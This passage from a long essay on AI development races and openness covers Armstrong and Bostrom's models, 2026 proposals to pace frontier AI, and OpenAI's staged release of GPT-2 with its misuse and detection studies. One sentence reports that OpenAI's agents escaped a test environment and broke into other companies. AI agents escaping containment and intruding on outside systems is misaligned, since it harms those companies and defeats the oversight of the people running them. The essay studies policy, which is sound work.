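However, Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, and lower enmity makes disaster less likely. In the no-information case, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so going from two teams to five would not raise the risk if enmity also fell from 1 to 0.4. The model does not show whether sharing would reduce enmity that much.

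Adding teams can reduce the risk. With private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones realize they will probably lose unless they take risks. If they also know each other's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to take risks too. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger created by this knowledge an information hazard.

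In the safest case, teams don't know their own capabilities. A publication policy can't bring that about, so this finding doesn't imply that AI labs should hide their progress. The authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A lab that stops announcing its results can at most move the race from public to private information, which lowers the risk from 42% to 33% in the first row of the table but raises it from 42% to 56% in the last.

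In that last row, a leader that knows it is at least 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. If capabilities are private, the leader doesn't know this and keeps taking risks even though its rival is no threat. Bostrom's 2017 paper cited the model as a reason to think openness about capabilities would make a race worse, but didn't mention this exception.

The result also depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. It assumes that teams can't learn from each other's publications, that the first AI ends the race, that no government or agreement can intervene, and that any increase in safety lowers a team's chance of winning. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, one commenter questioned the last assumption, arguing that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work in the real world.

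Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also thinks that safety can help a developer compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. The strategy includes publication, since other companies can adopt a safety method once it is public. If safety in the model won back half of the competitive advantage it takes away, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and the no-information risk for five teams in the table would fall from 60% to 20%.

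Amodei's evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting. He acknowledged that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He argued that this is a bad trade if the safety practices are still inadequate.

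### Mistrust and hidden progress

Secrecy can make a race worse. A developer that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are about to win. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes it harder for teams to agree to slow down. Their model doesn't include this effect, because it treats enmity between teams as fixed, whatever they hide.

Hidden progress is also hard to oversee. If developers agree to wait, each needs a way to check that the others are waiting.

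Developers may be able to solve this without publishing their methods. In 2017 Bostrom suggested that a trusted, neutral third party could monitor progress at different organizations, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps settle disputes. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes something similar, in which outside evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each leading company, check that it kept its commitments and report incidents.

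Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That finding might make rivals hurry, but governments could hardly regulate the speed of AI development without such information. The case for hiding it therefore seems weak unless coordination is impossible.

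### How large is the lead in 2026?

No one can measure the lead Bostrom cared about, since it would come just before superhuman AI. Researchers do measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. That lag is roughly how long people who can download a model but can't train one must wait for a new capability.

On general tests, open-weight models lag by about three to four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

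The lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public test questions, so the general figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. All these comparisons also leave out any stronger model that a company has built but not released.

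Most of these estimates are close to or below the six months in Bostrom's example. If the best closed developers had all stopped for six months in 2026 while open-weight developers carried on, the open-weight models might have caught up on general tests. This assumes that open-weight developers could have kept up their pace without new closed models to learn from.

The leading companies' closest rivals are other closed developers. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, and these differences are within the margin of error. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Earlier open publication may have helped the three companies reach similar scores, but keeping their weights secret has not been enough to give any of them a comfortable lead.

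### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," that described much the same problem as Bostrom. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

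Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

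In his November essay, Amodei opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times reported that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

This wait is a third to a half of the six months in Bostrom's example, and it restricts much less. A company could still use the new model for other work, and its researchers could keep using older models. A company that waited alone would therefore lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress. Its closest rivals are so near that even a shorter delay could let them overtake it, which is why the proposal relies on a law that binds every frontier company.

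Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Even if there were six more generations of models, as he supposed for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Axios, OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies in July. So a close race doesn't make every pause impossible, contrary to a strict reading of Bostrom. But Anthropic's announced delay is much shorter than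 six months, and both companies still had strong commercial reasons to resume.

Openness also limits what a waiting period can achieve. It would work only while the developer controls the model, since anyone who downloaded the weights could use the model for AI research at once. Even if the weights stay secret, an open-weight model of similar ability may appear about when a 90-day wait ends, going by Raschka's December figure of 93 days.

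## What happened when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI took almost nine months, from February to November 2019, to publish all of GPT-2, its text generator. Two students put a comparable model online after six months. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release, which could mean that the delay worked or that there was little harm to prevent.

### What the model could do

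GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It writes an article by repeatedly adding a likely next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had approved of. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as the first GPT.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, included samples of GPT-2's writing. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story in which a biologist from the University of La Paz finds a small valley. The story gave the unicorns four horns each. OpenAI got reasonable text about half the time on popular subjects such as Brexit, and worse results on technical ones. The model also sometimes described impossible events, such as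 fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI held back

In February OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

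OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today." It knew that some other researchers could build the same model, but it hoped that holding GPT-2 back would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, quotes OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. One senior staff member recalled colleagues wondering in 2018 whether they had made "deep fakes for text," and people advising against a release before that November's US elections. The same person said that withholding the model was also symbolic, because AI was progressing fast and staff thought researchers should start changing their publication habits before the need became urgent.

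OpenAI also wanted to speak publicly before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had suggested that a related model might one day generate "realistic, long articles," and OpenAI staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore serve some of OpenAI's purposes even if the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

### Four releases and four partners

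| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | A first report on risks and a template for sharing agreements |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | An updated report and a better detector |

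OpenAI's early posts call the two smallest models 117M and 345M.

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it described a plan for gradual release and named two mechanisms. Under one of them, staged release, it would publish a family of models over time and study the effects after each step. Before releasing the 355M model, for example, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how they were using the smallest one, and how soon other groups would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355M version.

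OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with four outside research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting GPT-2's text. OpenAI gave partners the model itself, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both.

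Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, summarized the legal agreement with partners in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the release. A partner could use the model only for an approved project and could not pass it on or make money from it. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send in any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partner's.

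The agreement made a leak less likely, but OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner. The agreement also let OpenAI veto research into the dangers of its own model.

### Who might misuse it

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill or money, who may have a political cause or just be curious.
- People with moderate programming skills, who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool.
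- "Advanced persistent threats," which are highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term plans, often working for governments.

They expected staged release to affect mainly the lower two tiers. A government that wanted a model like GPT-2 could train one.

OpenAI could observe amateurs more easily than skilled groups. It monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. After the press coverage in February, some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and acknowledged that skilled groups might be working where it could not see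 them. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which is fairly good evidence that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2 but poor evidence that governments weren't.

### Could people spot the text?

In an early study, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch asked readers whether they found articles written by GPT-2 credible. They used GPT-2 to continue a real New York Times article from its opening, and a person picked out some of the better results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. Because readers didn't see the worst samples, the study tested what a propagandist could do with an editor's help.

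A follow-up study tested stories without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model.

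The difference in credibility between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small gap as a reason to release the largest one in November. That was a sensible argument for the final release, but the big jump in credibility was between the 355M and 774M models. OpenAI had already released the 774M model in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up the follow-up.

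Some readers noticed mistakes, and one pointed out that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Many others explained errors away because the story seemed plausible, and nobody suggested in their written comments that a machine might be the author. However, all the stories were about one event in a distant place, and few readers could check the facts. The researchers also measured whether people believed a story, which doesn't show whether they would share it or change their politics because of it.

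### Could software spot it?

OpenAI's best detector correctly classified text from the largest model about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time in real use.

The gap between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is larger than it sounds, because most of the writing a detector has to check is by people. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a website, a detector that is right about 95% of the posts of each kind would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, it would flag 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and only 990 by people.

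Detection also got harder as the models grew. OpenAI's simplest detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. An attacker could make the text harder to detect by changing the model's word-selection settings, or by training it further on a particular kind of writing. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would need human judgment and account information, such as how quickly an account posts, as well as detectors. OpenAI published its best detector to help other researchers, but acknowledged that attackers could use it to practice evading detection.

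The Middlebury researchers further trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, each from a different ideology. The copies picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. In a test on a small sample, an existing detector caught little of their output. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so even a few flags on one account could justify suspicion. The study showed that extremists could produce propaganda this way, but the researchers did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, and OpenAI had found no group doing this.

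### Other researchers build their own

Staged release can keep a model from the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Several groups were soon able to publish an equivalent of GPT-2, and they made different choices about whether to do so.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that specialized in news. Participants in the team's study trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by humans. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers could not then work on defenses. The team published its smaller generators, its training code and detectors of every size. It did not release the largest generator publicly at first, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked them up on Google.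 In September the team released it publicly because others had published similar models by then.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2. He planned to publish his copy on July 1 unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used free computing power from Google, which he valued at around $43,000. OpenAI staff talked to him for an hour and gave him more detail about possible misuse, but he still planned to publish.

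Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he argued that researchers needed to get used to caution before somebody built something much more powerful. This convinced Leahy, who did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

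*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes Leahy's essays at length, reports that Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, so withholding it kept nothing dangerous off the internet. One commenter suspected that publishing a failed copy would have embarrassed Leahy, and that withholding it on principle made him look better. Another replied that Leahy's reasons were clear and that he had invited counterarguments from the start.

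Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 online on August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release. On standard tests it generally did slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the two had no earlier experience with language models and had adapted Grover's code. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided free. They thought publication was a reasonable first step against abuse because so many others could make such a copy and because they considered language models the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself but could not get access.

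Salesforce, a software company, followed in September with CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could choose the style of its text, including the style of an online forum for conspiracy theories. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL addressed that weakness. Salesforce published the weights and asked people not to use them to promote violence or hate, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. In a companion paper, some of the CTRL researchers argued that scientists could not be expected to regulate themselves. Shevlane found it arguably circular for researchers to justify a release by saying that researchers are incapable of restraint.

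Other companies followed OpenAI in holding back models. Hugging Face, which makes tools for language models, promised not to release a bigger version until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people overemphasized the risk of fake news but withheld its larger model out of respect for colleagues who took the risk seriously. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. Shevlane's senior OpenAI source believed that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

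Leahy, the Brown students and the teams behind Grover and CTRL all used Google's specialized chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that large models like GPT-2 were good marketing for the chips, since for a while they were much easier to train on Google's hardware than on other hardware. OpenAI's staged release depended on other researchers holding back, but Google's chip business benefited when they trained large models.

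### Was it hype?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract media attention. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

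Perplexity measures roughly how badly a model predicts the words that actually come next, so lower scores are better. GPT-2 improved the record from 18.3 to 17.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to follow a long passage. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, pointed to the LAMBADA result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. A fake article also has to keep to its subject over a long passage. The critics were right that the method was not new, but earlier models had not produced text of this quality.

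Shevlane noted that a lab that develops a powerful new capability gets both scientific credit and responsibility for the risk, so any lab in OpenAI's position would sound as if it were claiming the credit when it warned about the risk. People would probably have suspected OpenAI of hype even if its motives had been pure.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before academics could, and that it had published a short list of possible harms instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure," because no manufacturer could fix the problem and OpenAI had set no date for full release. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, and it feared that other companies would take the decision as permission to publish less.

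OpenAI answered some of this later. In May it set out a plan for releasing the larger models and offered access to partners, and in August it published an assessment with data. But AI researchers outside the four partner groups had to wait for the larger models along with everyone else, which slowed some of the people best placed to find out what GPT-2 could do.

Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was unsure whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He estimated that training a copy would take a month and cost $50,000, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. He expected that nobody would manage it for at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. But the most serious attackers, such as a foreign government trying to influence an election, could easily find $100,000, while small groups that might build defenses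 could not.

The Brown students supported Howard's cost estimate by arriving at the same figure, $50,000. His case for release, like Zellers's and the students', depended on the idea that people need a text generator to catch machine-written text. The evidence for this was mixed. Grover recognized its own writing with 92% accuracy. But when OpenAI built detectors for GPT-2's output, RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to generate text, did better than a version of GPT-2 of equivalent size. Defenders still needed samples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI could publish those without releasing the weights, and it did.

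Zelikman was responding to an earlier essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. When someone flooded a US regulator with false comments against net neutrality, people could detect them because the wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have worded each comment differently. He expected a copy to appear within months and conceded that governments and large companies could build their own. He still thought OpenAI was right, largely because researchers could practice on a case with modest stakes before facing a more serious one.

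### What the nine months achieved

Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Judging by the Brown students' copy, the delay was just over six months, so the last two and a half months of OpenAI's schedule protected very little. OpenAI said in November that, although others had released larger models since August, it had kept to the plan so that the field would have a complete test case.

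Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, but the weeks after August 22 offer a rough comparison, because anyone could then download a near-equivalent of the full model. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. If large numbers of spammers had been waiting for the weights, some sign of them would probably have appeared by then, so the delay probably prevented little visible harm, at least in the short run. This evidence is weak because eleven weeks is not long, attackers may not have heard of the students' copy, and the most capable ones would have hidden what they were doing.

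Withholding GPT-2's weights delayed their spread, but it may also have encouraged people to copy the model, and so hastened the spread of the skills and code for making others. Zellers's team built Grover after finding that OpenAI would give it only limited access to GPT-2, and the Brown students had a similar reason. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it "much cooler." The Grover team's training code then made the Brown students' work easier.

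The delay did give researchers time to study the model. In April, one of OpenAI's policy staff warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough evidence to make good decisions. By November they had the reader surveys, several detectors and the extremism study. Most of this work needed access to the model and didn't depend on secrecy, and a full release in February would have let many more researchers take part. The advantage of waiting was that OpenAI could still have decided against releasing the full model if the results had been alarming.

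Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations, each of which came from a problem that OpenAI had run into:

1. AI researchers should build frameworks for weighing benefits against harms before publication, which OpenAI had found difficult to do.
2. They should make it easier for outsiders to study risks. An organization might vet researchers once and then let them use several models on the same terms, though every additional partner makes a leak more likely.
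3. Laboratories should talk to one another about unpublished work. OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the third problem. Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply. Neither they nor Salesforce contacted OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Leahy, who did talk with OpenAI, was the only one who held back from publishing.

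In 2020 Shevlane's senior OpenAI source predicted that within about two years it would look "really, really odd" that researchers had released everything as open source. Several leading companies have since stopped publishing their best models, but others still give away the weights of models that are only months behind those.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

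Clark had also become warier of policies that rest on one confident forecast. *GPT2, Five Years On* reproduces a passage in which Clark favored a few ideas that would be good in any future and warned that governments rarely give back powers. One such idea was to have more people, including some with links to governments, track what AI systems can do. By that standard, the surveys and detection studies were more worthwhile than withholding the model, because they would have been useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

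## How far did the Oxford work shape the GPT-2 decision?

Oxford researchers seem to have influenced OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 mainly through a 2018 report they wrote with OpenAI staff and through the report's lead author, who then moved to OpenAI. There is little sign that Bostrom's paper on openness affected the decision, and Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper too late to affect it.

### Which work came first

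Bostrom's paper had been available since 2016, so OpenAI's staff could have read it well before they announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe released theirs in December 2019, a month after OpenAI published the largest version of the model. They wrote in response to the debate OpenAI had started, and used GPT-2 and its imitators as examples.

Bostrom's paper came early enough to influence the GPT-2 decision, but it doesn't explain it well. Bostrom mainly feared a race, whereas OpenAI said it was worried about misuse. He also favored openness in the near term, so someone who applied his advice strictly in 2019 would probably have published GPT-2.

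### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how people might use AI to harm others, and what researchers and governments could do about it. The report grew out of the February 2017 workshop in Oxford. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). Seven worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), including Allan Dafoe and the lead author, Miles Brundage. Four worked at Cambridge and three at OpenAI.

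*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It covered digital attacks such as automated phishing, physical attacks such as explosives carried by drones, and political threats such as surveillance and disinformation. It left out the danger that developers racing one another would cut corners on safety, which its authors called real and urgent but beyond the report's scope. Bostrom had discussed that race at length but had treated misuse, the report's main subject, only briefly.

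Brundage and colleagues thanked Bostrom for comments, but the only work of his they cited was his book *Superintelligence*. One passage does resemble his earlier paper on openness. Bostrom wrote that openness is "not a binary variable" and has several dimensions, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that "openness is not a binary variable" and perhaps has multiple axes. Brundage worked at Bostrom's institute and may well have read the paper, but academics use the phrase often enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

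The section of the report most relevant to GPT-2 is on "different openness models." It discusses whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding, or not publish it, for security reasons, and suggests several approaches to investigate.

One idea was risk assessment before publication, in which researchers would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available and then decide how much to publish. Security researchers often do something similar when they demonstrate that a flaw exists but don't release a working tool for exploiting it. An AI developer could publish anything from a vague description to a trained model with code and tutorials. The less it shared, the more skill and computing power attackers would need to recreate the capability, but honest researchers would need more too. The authors' example was software that imitates a particular person's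 voice, which could help criminals but also people who test a company's defenses. They imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until protections were ready, while still crediting its writers for being first.

Another was "central access licensing." Customers would use an AI system on the provider's computers without receiving its code, as they already did with commercial services for tasks such as image recognition. The provider could limit how fast anyone used the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms. But users might be able to reconstruct a model by studying its answers, and a few providers would gain a lot of power. Some people at the workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

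The authors also suggested sharing regimes that favor safety and security. Developers would give hazardous capabilities only to organizations that met certain conditions, such as having good information security or accepting random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks in somewhat similar groups. The members would publish if they concluded that wider release would do no harm.

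The authors offered all of this as a research agenda. They asked, for example, whether risk assessment would be premature while AI was still little used in critical systems. They warned that concerns about misuse should not become "an excuse" for secrecy that really served a company's competitive interests, and said that anyone who adopted new restrictions should explain the reasons in public.

OpenAI's later conduct matches several of these ideas:

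| Idea in the 2018 report | Nearest equivalent in the GPT-2 release |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before publishing | OpenAI listed possible misuses in February 2019 and published a fuller assessment in August |
| Provide access without giving away the system | Some research partners could use the larger models through a secure interface, but the public could not |
| Share with selected organizations first | Four research partners got early access on agreed terms |
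| Explain restrictions publicly | OpenAI announced what it was withholding and why |

None of the 2018 proposals involved releasing a family of models in order of size, and OpenAI didn't describe that method until May 2019. OpenAI doesn't seem to have started with a finished plan from Oxford or anywhere else.

### People who worked on both

Brundage had moved to OpenAI by February 2019 and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with six others. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also helped write the 2018 report while working at OpenAI. Brundage was listed first on the May update that introduced staged release.

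OpenAI thanked eleven people for comments on drafts of the post. They included Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI policy at FHI, and Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who had contributed to the 2018 report from Yale. Eight months later, Crootof (2019) wrote about the same subject for the website Lawfare, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Shevlane and Dafoe in turn thanked Brundage, Clark and Ding for comments on their paper.

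So a small group of people in Oxford and San Francisco knew one another and read one another's drafts. But the acknowledgments don't show what a reader advised or whether the authors took the advice. In their November 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues also thanked Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had put their own copy of GPT-2 online while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

Working on the 2018 report also did not commit anyone to OpenAI's approach. The report's fifth-named author was Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, yet the foundation publicly criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2.

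### What OpenAI cited

In the announcement, OpenAI justified its decision by quoting its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter says that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future," and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. According to Shevlane, OpenAI wrote the Charter soon after the Malicious Use report came out, and no other prominent AI lab was publicly making this argument at the time.

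The report could have influenced the Charter, given the timing. But more than a year before the Oxford workshop, Sutskever had written to his colleagues about eventually becoming less open. The Charter may only have made public what OpenAI's leaders already believed.

The announcement contains one possible reference to the 2018 report. OpenAI wrote that people might use language models for "malicious purposes," and linked those two words. On the current version of the page, links to other websites are labeled as opening in a new window. This link has no such label, and neither does the link to the Charter, so it probably leads to another page on OpenAI's site. That page could be about the 2018 report, which OpenAI helped write, but the missing label doesn't show that it is.

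Other parallels are clearer. OpenAI cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long experience of debating responsible publication, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had recommended learning from both. OpenAI also wanted governments to track the spread and progress of AI more systematically, and the 2018 report had suggested more rigorous tracking. Someone who had never read the report could have thought of either point, but three of the people who wrote the announcement had also helped write the report.

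The November 2019 report's 82 references include neither Bostrom's paper nor the Malicious Use report. They do include a July 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone on reducing malicious uses of research into synthetic media (artificial text, images, audio and video). Solaiman and colleagues cited it when they discussed better ways to share models with outside researchers. The paper appeared five months after the first GPT-2 release, so it could have influenced only OpenAI's later thinking.

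The missing citations are weak evidence that the Oxford work had no influence. Brundage and Clark, the second and third authors of the November report, knew the 2018 report and could have drawn on it without citing it. But the reference list doesn't support presenting GPT-2's release as an application of Oxford research.

### What OpenAI staff remembered

The best evidence about motives comes from Shevlane's doctoral thesis, for which he interviewed 42 people between 2019 and 2021. One of them, an OpenAI employee who had helped to write the Malicious Use report, told him that with publication norms "talk is cheap," and that it was harder to do something about them. So at least one participant apparently saw GPT-2 as a chance to act on a question that the report had only raised.

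Interviewees also recalled experiences unrelated to Oxford. A senior staff member described playing with GPT-2 on a laptop in an airport around December 2018 or January 2019. The model wrote fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The staff member posted samples for colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and thought the samples had alarmed people. Another interviewee mentioned misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 US elections. These experiences could have made OpenAI cautious even if nobody there had read a paper on openness.

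None of the staff Shevlane quotes on the decision mentions Bostrom's 2017 paper. Shevlane himself credits the Malicious Use report with some of the conceptual groundwork. He also calls *Superintelligence* a seminal text for the loose community that worried about the long-term dangers of AI. Bostrom may therefore have affected the decision indirectly, by persuading people years earlier that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This would help explain why staff wanted to change publication habits before the models became really dangerous.

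The idea of malicious use also came partly from outside Oxford. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found was in an online answer by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow in August 2016, six months before the workshop. Goodfellow thought that discussions of AI safety focused too much on machines with the wrong goals and too little on people with harmful goals. Brundage and colleagues later thanked him for his comments.

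The staff Shevlane interviewed were explaining a controversial decision after the fact and had a reason to emphasize its principles. Shevlane was an Oxford researcher who wrote with Dafoe, so he may have been more likely to notice Oxford's role. But his main source admitted that OpenAI wanted to frame the debate before Google could, which suggests the source wasn't just trying to look principled.

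### Other explanations

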